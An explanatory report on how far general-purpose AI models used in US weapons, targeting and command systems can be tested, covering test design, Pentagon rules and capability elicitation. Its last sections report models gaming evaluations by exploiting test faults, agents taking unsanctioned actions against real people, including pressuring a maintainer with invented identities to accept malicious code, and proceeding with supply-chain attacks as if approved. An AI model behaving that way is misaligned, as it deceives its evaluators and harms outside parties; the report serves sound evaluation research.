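# How far general-purpose AI models in weapons and command systems can be tested

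## What does weapons testing assume, and what do general-purpose models change?

Test and evaluation is how an armed force finds out what a weapon does, and how often it fails, before units take it to war. Testers run the weapon under stated conditions and record the results, and evaluators compare them with what the buyer asked for. An official, usually from outside the test organisation, then weighs the evaluators' judgement against need, cost and schedule and decides whether to field the system.

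Armed forces developed these habits by testing aircraft, missiles and guns. They now also buy general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. These are also called foundation models, and the best-known kind are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As with a missile, testers can try only a small part of what such a model might meet and do. The important question is whether they have any basis for predicting the rest from the part they tried.

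### Testing a missile seeker

A weapon programme starts from a requirement, which is a number with conditions attached, such as a maximum miss distance against a moving ship. Together, the conditions make up the operational envelope, the stated range within which the weapon has to work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft's altitude range, cruising speed range and permissible weather. Testers break the envelope into factors, the conditions that may change the result, and pick levels for each factor, the values they will try. In a bomb-dropping example from AFOTEC (2009), the US Air Force's operational test centre, altitude is one factor, with levels between 5,000 and 25,000 feet, and the type of threat nearby is another. A test point combines one level from every factor.

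DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a worked example from the Pentagon's operational test office, applies this to a guided weapon with an infrared seeker. Against moving ships, the operational test varies:

- sun elevation (five levels, one of them night)
- target type (small or large, slow or fast)
- range (under or over 40 nautical miles)
- the side of the ship that faces the weapon (four levels)
- defences such as jamming and camouflage.

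Even without the defences, there are 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 160 combinations, and the plan has 80 runs. In nearly all of the testing, the aircraft carries the seeker towards the target without releasing the weapon, so each run costs little. Operational testers fire only two live shots at moving ships, after four in earlier phases.

On each run, testers measure the distance between the seeker's aim point and the one the planners chose. That measurement is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right. A missile's oracle is easy to apply, but people still argue about it. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*, a review by a US expert panel from before 1998, describes "scoring conferences" at which six to eight people decide whether a failure should count, often with much disagreement.

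Developmental testing checks the system against the contract and its key performance figures. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines operational testing as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment where they will use it. The seeker makes 60 carried runs against ships in the developmental and integrated phases, then 80 in operational testing.

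### Why 80 runs can cover conditions nobody tried

Testers do not treat the 160 combinations as 160 separate unknowns. They fit a statistical model of this form:

aiming error = average + effect of each factor + effect of each pair of factors + chance

For the four factors above, the model has 55 unknown numbers: one for the average, 11 for the individual factors and 43 for pairs of factors. (The defences add more.) Testers can estimate them from 80 well-chosen runs, and the fitted model then predicts the error for combinations that no one flew.

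Some estimates are more precise than others. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. For a shift of two standard deviations, DOT&E calculates a power of 99 percent for target range but only 56 percent for sun elevation. It accepts the lower figure because earlier phases supply more information.

All of this depends on two assumptions. The formula has no term for interactions among three or more factors, so these must be negligible, and nothing can change abruptly between the levels tested. Both assumptions are reasonable for a seeker. Heat contrast changes gradually as the sun climbs, and a seeker that works at 20 and at 40 miles will very probably work at 30. Where behaviour does not vary smoothly, it varies by known classes, so one small, slow boat can stand for others. Engineers also know most of the exceptions, so testers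 can check them directly. The Department of Defense guidebook gives two: the behaviour of aircraft and shells changes abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and two-way voice links become sharply less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

Weapons testers have used this reasoning to extrapolate far beyond what they tested. The National Academies panel examined an Army missile that cost several million dollars a round. The main factors could be combined in 72 ways and the Army had eight missiles, so coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests exercise, could not exceed about 11 percent. The Army planned to calibrate a simulation with the shots, then use it to extrapolate from 21 remotely controlled vehicles to a battalion of about 150.

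The panel had reservations about the general practice. Operational tests tended to stay with the most likely environments, so performance under heavy stress was poorly known. Averages can also hide failures, since a 60 percent hit rate might mean 60 percent everywhere, or 100 percent in most environments and zero in the rest. Conventional testing is therefore imperfect, but testers can at least list the conditions, here 72 combinations, and they have a physical reason to expect few surprises between the ones they test.

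### What machine learning takes away

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the US Department of Defense's research and engineering office, explains how this limits testing. When a system has very many possible states, comprehensive testing is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope, so that they can interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would give them this description.

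The Department of Defense guidebook warns that small changes in input can produce sudden large changes in output, and that regions of bad performance may be scattered throughout the envelope instead of along its edge. In most cases no theory predicts where these changes will occur, so designed experiments like the seeker's tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is. The guidebook recommends measuring average performance with traditional designs and searching separately for the worst case, using adversarial methods that test between the design points. The Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties that AI components bring. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and DOT&E concedes that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test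 the complexity of AI models.

Many learned systems perform well on inputs that fall between test points, but testers have no general way to establish a limit on how badly a system might perform on an untested input.

A target classifier, which is a single-task system, might label each image as a warship, merchant ship, decoy or nothing. Its input space, meaning all the inputs it could receive, is too large to test in full. There are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and the classifier may fail on one that looks ordinary to a person. But it has only four possible outputs. A tester who knows what each image shows can mark every answer, count how often the system mistakes a merchant ship for a warship, and estimate that rate for similar images. The worst the classifier itself can do is return the wrong label, and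 the designers of the rest of the weapon can plan for that.

### What a general-purpose model adds

A general-purpose model has the same trouble with inputs as a classifier, but its outputs are not limited in the same way. This is because of how developers make it. According to the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), they pretrain it by taking a huge body of data, removing parts of each example and training a very large neural network to restore them. For a language model, the missing part is typically the next word. Some of these networks have more than 100 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

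A network that predicts the next word well across medical notes, computer programs, chess commentary and legal arguments has picked up something of each subject, though no one listed those skills beforehand. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write programs from a plain description somewhat surprised its own developers. Testers therefore have to establish which other tasks the model can be relied on for, as well as how well it does the task it was bought for. A model's capability surface is everything that some input in some setting can get it to do, whether or not anyone has tested it, and testers have no complete list of it to work through, as they would with a set of 72 combinations.

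Buyers usually adapt a pretrained model through further training, instructions, or connections to documents and software. The National Academies committee saw an advantage in this for the Air Force, since one tested base model can support many applications with less testing for each. But it also noted that applications built on one base model will probably inherit its failure modes, and that when an adapted model fails, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the base, the adaptation, or the interaction between them.

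Then there is the matter of getting a different answer to the same question. A language model does not compute a sentence. At each step it computes a score z for every word or word fragment that could come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising the "temperature", T, gives less likely fragments a greater chance of being drawn. Suppose the model can choose only between "hostile", with a score of 2, and "unknown", with a score of 1. It writes "hostile" 73 percent of the time at T = 1 and 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5. The text that follows builds on whichever word was drawn. Turning the randomness off does not always make the output repeatable. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems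 In Military Command and Control*, cite studies in which repeated runs differed substantially even under settings that users expect to be deterministic.

Missiles also scatter, which is why the seeker's formula includes a chance term. But missile shots scatter around an aim point, by distances that can be measured in metres. Two answers from a language model may differ in kind, such as a recommendation to strike and a request for more imagery, and there is no obvious scale for averaging them.

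The effect grows when the model works as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and using the results. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of staying on its usual path at each step, it stays on that path through 20 steps only about 36 percent of the time. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers of agents have to judge whole sequences of actions rather than single outputs, and they identify eight assumptions behind established testing practice that hold less well for agents.

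### Where armed forces use these models

How much this matters depends on how the output is used. The most widespread American military use is drafting text. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal announced in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, with ChatGPT supporting document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude is missing because its developer, Anthropic, refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. A logistics summary has no single correct version, so testers have only a poor oracle, but a staff officer can read the draft before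 anyone acts on it.

A model that ranks targets or courses of action is a decision aid, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. There is public evidence of such use in wartime. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary that draws on press reports, says US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. It says the command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but that total covers all strikes, so it can't be used to work out how many began as a model's suggestion.

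The National Academies committee observed that recommender systems can tolerate more error than autonomous control systems. That is true of film suggestions but less reassuring in targeting, because an officer can remove a bad target from a list but can't see one that the model left out. Time for review may also be short, since a thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people share the work.

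Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, would go further in the same direction. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials at the Department of War (the Pentagon's name for itself since a 2025 executive order) describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They state that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the effort starts with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department elsewhere gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which is compatible with a person approving each strike but could still give the agents a large role. The announcement also doesn't show that the system is in use.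 As of August, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status.

None of these official and press accounts describes a general-purpose model directly controlling a missile, a drone or a gun. They would not cover classified work, so this is weak evidence that no one is trying. Such a system would in one respect be easier to test than a drafting tool, because the weapon's controls accept only a few commands and testers could again check whether it hit the right target. But its inputs would still be unpredictable, and there might be no one to stop a wrong command before it took effect.

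The nearest public case is a cyber weapon. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises Army documents, first reported by The Intercept, on a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. According to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists. Experts warned The Intercept that the agents might pass through civilian systems, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. Testers could watch an agent in a replica of one utility's network, but the networks it crosses in service would depend partly on choices it makes after release.

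## Which testing rules apply to these models today?

The United States publishes its military testing rules more fully than other countries do. Its directives, instructions and manuals are binding, while its guidebooks are only advisory. The broadest of these rules apply to a general-purpose model in a command system, but most of the specific ones do not.

### The AI manual and what it leaves out

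The general rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which requires operational testers to evaluate a system in the form that units will receive, with trained operators, against the threats it is likely to face during its service life. Tests must include any extreme conditions that matter to the operation, and planners scale the amount of testing to the risk. The instruction covers systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition process, and its statement of scope makes no exception for AI, so a battle management system bought this way must undergo operational testing even if it contains a language model.

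The method should come from a second document, Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon's operational test office issued on the same day in December 2024. But paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes every large language model. Reinforcement learning trains a system on how well a whole sequence of choices turned out, and many developers of language models use it too. The manual therefore mostly covers supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as a target classifier does.

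The Department of War doesn't seem to have revised the manual. In July 2026 its official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the original date and no changes, although the department had added a new manual on cyber testing that February.

The manual isn't entirely consistent about the exclusion. It requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A ship classifier can mislabel a ship but can't hallucinate in that sense, so this requirement was probably written with language models in mind.

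For the systems it does cover, the manual relies heavily on data that the developer never sees. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. Testers then hold back an independent test dataset, which must have no examples in common with the other three. This guards against a developer tuning the model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well only on the test data.

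The independent set has to represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. It must also mix familiar examples with out-of-distribution ones, which are kinds of example missing from the training data. If a classifier learned from photographs of ships in clear weather, testers might add ships in fog. The set is supposed to grow over time.

Testers must also decide in advance what would count as enough testing. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the tests include the combinations of features found in the field. Evaluators also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes outside its expected limits. Tests must include attempts to deceive the model, poison its data or extract information from it. After the system is fielded, testers support monitoring and the ability to return to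 an earlier version.

Some of the manual's requirements would carry over easily to a language model. Testers can watch whether an officer notices a bad recommendation, and they can keep an old version of the model ready. Other requirements would be difficult to meet even if the Pentagon finished the manual and dropped the exclusion. Commercial developers rarely disclose all the text they train on, so a tester can't confirm that a test scenario was absent from it. The manual also wants contracts to give testers the model's architecture and trained parameters, which the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. Open-weight models solve that part, since anyone can download the parameters. The metrics the manual names, such as accuracy, precision and recall, all need a clear way to tell whether an output is correct, and there isn't one for a proposed course of action.

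The manual would also cover only part of some real systems. The targeting platform Maven began as a project to recognise objects in drone footage, and the command in the Iran campaign reportedly used Claude on top of it. The manual would cover a vision model that labels a vehicle but exclude the language model that ranks it. But it tells testers to consider "the combined outcomes" of all the models in a system. Nobody has publicly explained how to do that when one of the models has no approved test procedure.

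### What the guidebooks put in place of comprehensive testing

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as still at an early stage and says later editions will cover it further. Its executive summary also states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and recommends four alternatives.

Testers should join a project early, while developers are still choosing data and models, and help write requirements that a test programme can check. They should also use test results to shape the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system, so that it can limit use where testing finds a weakness. For a general-purpose model, this last step may matter most, because only that plan narrows the range of situations the model will face.

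The fourth recommendation is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a defined region rather than testing a sample. An engineer might prove that no change of brightness below a certain size can make a classifier misclassify a merchant ship as a warship. Researchers have produced such proofs for fairly small networks. Language models with tens of billions of parameters are far too large for these techniques, and no one can mathematically define the set of all harmless rewordings of an intelligence report.

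Automated tools can carry out the adversarial search that the guidebook recommends, using each result to choose the next input. All of these tools require an accredited simulation to run the system in. Engineers can build one for a drone in flight, but a simulation for a headquarters would have to reproduce the reports, orders and arguments of a war.

Reliability also needs a new measure. Engineers rate a radar by its average time between failures, but software does not wear out, and machine learning errors do not follow a familiar failure curve. The guidebook proposes that testers keep the full performance history and give decision makers more than one number.

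The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It estimates that such a machine may meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces. It concludes that no single test method can produce enough evidence, and that testers should combine simulation, formal analysis and live trials into an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. Simulators that run faster than real time could cover trillions of scenarios, but that coverage is useful only if the scenarios include the conditions that matter and the simulator models them accurately.

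Decision aids that do not physically act are outside this guidebook's scope. That removes models that rank targets for an officer to approve.

### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

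An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals from senior officials. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must all agree before formal development begins. The same officials must agree again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new orders. They also check for plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy interference, with more thorough testing where a mistaken attack would have worse consequences.

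The tests must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. After initial operational testing, any change to the system requires checks that critical safety features still work, and each new "operating state" needs its own tests. A change to the "state transition matrix", the table of which state can follow which, may require the whole weapon to repeat operational testing.

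These last rules assume software with a list of states, such as searching, tracking, homing and aborted for a missile. A language model has no such list, and the directive gives no obvious way to tell whether a new model version or a reworded instruction creates a new state. Engineers could wrap the model in conventional software that has states, but the tests would then be based on the wrapper's states and could miss changes in the model's behaviour.

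The review also has exceptions. A 2023 Department of Defense statement limits it to autonomous weapons "that do not meet specific exemptions", one of which covers supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. An official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that cyber weapons are exempt. Other policies govern these weapons. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents would therefore not need this review even if they worked without human oversight.

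Outsiders cannot easily tell how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense reasonably inferred that either no proposal had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. In 2023, officials said the process had started but declined to discuss particular weapons.

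Instruction 5000.98 could apply to all four of the uses below. The more specific rules divide them up like this:

| Use of a general-purpose model | AI manual 5000.101 | Autonomous systems guidebook | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarising | Excluded | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | Excluded | Out of scope | Covers the weapon fired, not the ranking |
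| Selecting and engaging targets in a physical weapon | Excluded | In scope | In scope |
| Attacking computer networks | Excluded | Probably out of scope | Exempt |

The argument over definitions has centered on the second row. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would include the software that proposes targets. Reviewers would also have to assess a system made of many programs from many suppliers, which is much harder to test than a single weapon.

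### Changes since 2025

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements, including test requirements, unless they come from statute. Very little of what this section has described is statute. The law forbids a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production before it completes initial operational testing, but a chatbot or a planning agent is unlikely to count as such a programme. Manual 5000.101 and both guidebooks are the department's own policy or advice. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, though it has its own waiver procedure. The board can therefore waive most of the testing that a general-purpose model would otherwise face.

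In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. That office issued Manual 5000.101 and has to write the missing procedures for generative AI. The manual was only nineteen months old in July 2026, so the lack of an update by then doesn't show that the cuts caused a delay, though losing staff can't have made the work easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department needed to update its test policies to support its own modernisation plans.

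The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, aims to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. There is no public sign of a new version.

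The lack of an announcement doesn't prove much here. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that in April 2026 officials approved a revision to another important department document, its targeting doctrine, without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI does start initiating actions, though, some decision aids could meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and need senior approval, even if the model inside them hasn't changed.

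Although some changes loosen the rules, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. The code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. These checks would apply to code that a language model writes for a fire-control program, but no published rule requires as much checking of the model's advice on whom to fire at.

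Congress has mostly asked for information and a framework for assessing AI models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the framework, which is to be department-wide and is due in 2027. An enacted provision summarised by AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology involved and how long the waiver will last. The committees, at least, would then know the answer to the question that Breaking Defense had to leave open.

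### Britain, NATO and the law on new weapons

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 and followed with test guidance in 2026. It covers the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout its life, while the American manual covers one kind of testing. It also makes named senior officers in each part of defence responsible for the use of AI, but it is less clear about how to test a language model.

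NATO has no power to certify its members' weapons. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits members to six principles. Under the reliability principle, an AI application should have explicit, well-defined use cases and be tested within them throughout its life.

The same idea appears in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the autonomous systems guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, while Russia, China and India have not. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" within a system's well-defined uses, but it is a political commitment and sets no number of tests. Unlike a missile, a general-purpose model doesn't come with its uses defined, so the buyer has to define them. An open portal such as GenAI.mil has no well-defined uses to test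 within.

Treaty law adds one firm duty, in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires a legal review of the weapons it acquires. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, and states rarely publish their reviews.

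Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. They ask whether it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether a user can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether its effects will stay within lawful limits. They also check for treaties that ban it outright. To answer these questions, lawyers need testers to tell them how accurate the weapon is in the conditions of its intended use, how often it fails, what happens when it does, and how far its blast and fragments reach. The seeker trials described earlier provide much of this information because they show aiming error for each kind of target and range.

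If a general-purpose model chooses the target, the warhead's effects stay the same, but whether anyone can direct the weapon at a military objective depends on the model's choices. The reviewer needs to know how often the model picks a civilian object, across the reports and images it will normally receive. That requires a stated use, a representative sample of those inputs and an error rate measured on that sample. No current American manual explains how to produce the sample or the error rate for a language model.

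If the model only recommends targets, governments may disagree about whether it counts as a "means or method of warfare". A ministry that decides it doesn't will review the weapon, such as a missile, but not the model's recommendations.

These reviews may also have to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 that covers only systems that stop drones. Legal reviews of these weapons should finish within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the required information. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals before the paperwork is finished. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that the department released a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to read a test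 report on a jammer or an interceptor. Because the 10 days start only when the information arrives, reviewers have a reason to insist on the error rates before they begin.

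## What can a model do that its testers did not look for?

A legal reviewer can ask for an error rate only on a task that someone has specified. General-purpose models can also do tasks that nobody has specified, and testers have to search for these abilities. The results depend on both the model and how the testers search.

### What a failed attempt shows

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers reword the prompt, connect the model to software tools, let it work for longer, or train it further on examples of the task. Suppose they ask a model to schedule air-to-air refuelling for 40 aircraft, and the schedule leaves three of them short of fuel. They now know that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much computing. A different set-up might do better, which gives a simple inequality:

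best score in the set-ups tried ≤ best score in all possible set-ups

A model may fail a task when the prompt is worded one way and succeed when it is worded another way, so its test score is a lower bound on its ability. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. This problem hardly arises with a missile, because its range doesn't depend on how the launch order is worded.

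In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change with the test set-up. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The limit for each attempt ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens (words or word fragments), depending on the benchmark. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

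| Benchmark | Usual and extended token budget | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
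| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain come from the same runs and overlap, so they can't be added together. Results also varied widely around the averages, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. A tester who stopped at the usual budget on Humanity's Last Exam would have understated the models' scores by about 12 points. On HealthBench, however, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so testing with the same small budget each time can understate each new generation by more than the one before. On a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

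These scores count a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, most scores fell. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. A staff officer usually gets one plan and has no software to check which draft is correct. The lower score therefore probably better predicts how a decision aid will perform in service, while the higher one suggests what a determined user or an enemy could get from the model.

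More effort doesn't always draw out an ability. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study of how people and models judge research, reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 72 records of work by the two best performers, then trying several styles of prompt, brought no improvement over a direct question. That could mean that the model lacked the ability, or that these methods missed it. To tell the two apart, researchers need a model with an ability they know is there. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested elicitation methods this way, using "password-locked" models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers still build test models with hidden properties, as in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), though a skill someone hid on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody knew about.

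Experienced testers also misjudge how long a test will stay difficult. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a network fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and that there were no human defenders, so the result should be read with caution. But the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guide, and AISI describes what it measured as a minimum.

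Testers have no rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), proposes extrapolating test results to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. For a military system, those people would include a hostile intelligence service, whose budget for prompting and further training the model could well exceed the test team's.

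### One model, three scores

Lower-bound reasoning assumes that a success is real. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble with this assumption when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for ten hours.

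Sol often got its marks by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. METR calls this cheating, and it detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. The horizon depends on how METR treats those attempts:

- As failures, they give about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
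- As successes, they push it beyond 270 hours, well past the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. At 2,000 working hours a year, the interval runs from under two days to almost six years. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

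Counting the attempts as failures is the usual method and gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do, but it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes mixes the ability to do the tasks with skill at getting a pass mark. Weapons testers argue over scoring too, but reclassifying one of the seeker's 80 runs would change its hit rate by little more than one percentage point.

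Sol isn't unusual in this. AISI counts an attempt to cheat whenever a model takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it meant to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found such attempts in every model it checked, and The Decoder gives the rates as 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. AISI's automated monitor probably missed some cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Asking the models didn't help much, as they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI also has people read the transcripts behind its published scores, which is slow even when each task has a hidden code to find. Reviewing a campaign plan this way would be harder, because no code would show that the model had reached the goal. AISI names military decision-making among the fields where unintended actions could do serious harm.

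### Actions nobody asked for

In July 2026 some of these shortcuts affected people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cyber security challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

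AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it look impossible by the permitted route. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, but had not told them what other uses were allowed. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the information to solve the task as intended.

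AISI then built a simulation to look for the same kind of attack, a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, again with classifiers off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put only listed, local systems in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out the attack. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes went ahead as if a person had agreed, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

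OpenAI confirmed that agents from one of its internal evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems after an error left a test environment connected to the internet.

None of this shows that a drafting tool on GenAI.mil would attack anyone. The agents had hacking tools and instructions to hack, and their normal filters were off. AISI saw few events, can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere, and notes that the public doesn't get models in this form. These caveats are less reassuring for the Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents, whose job would be to attack live networks.

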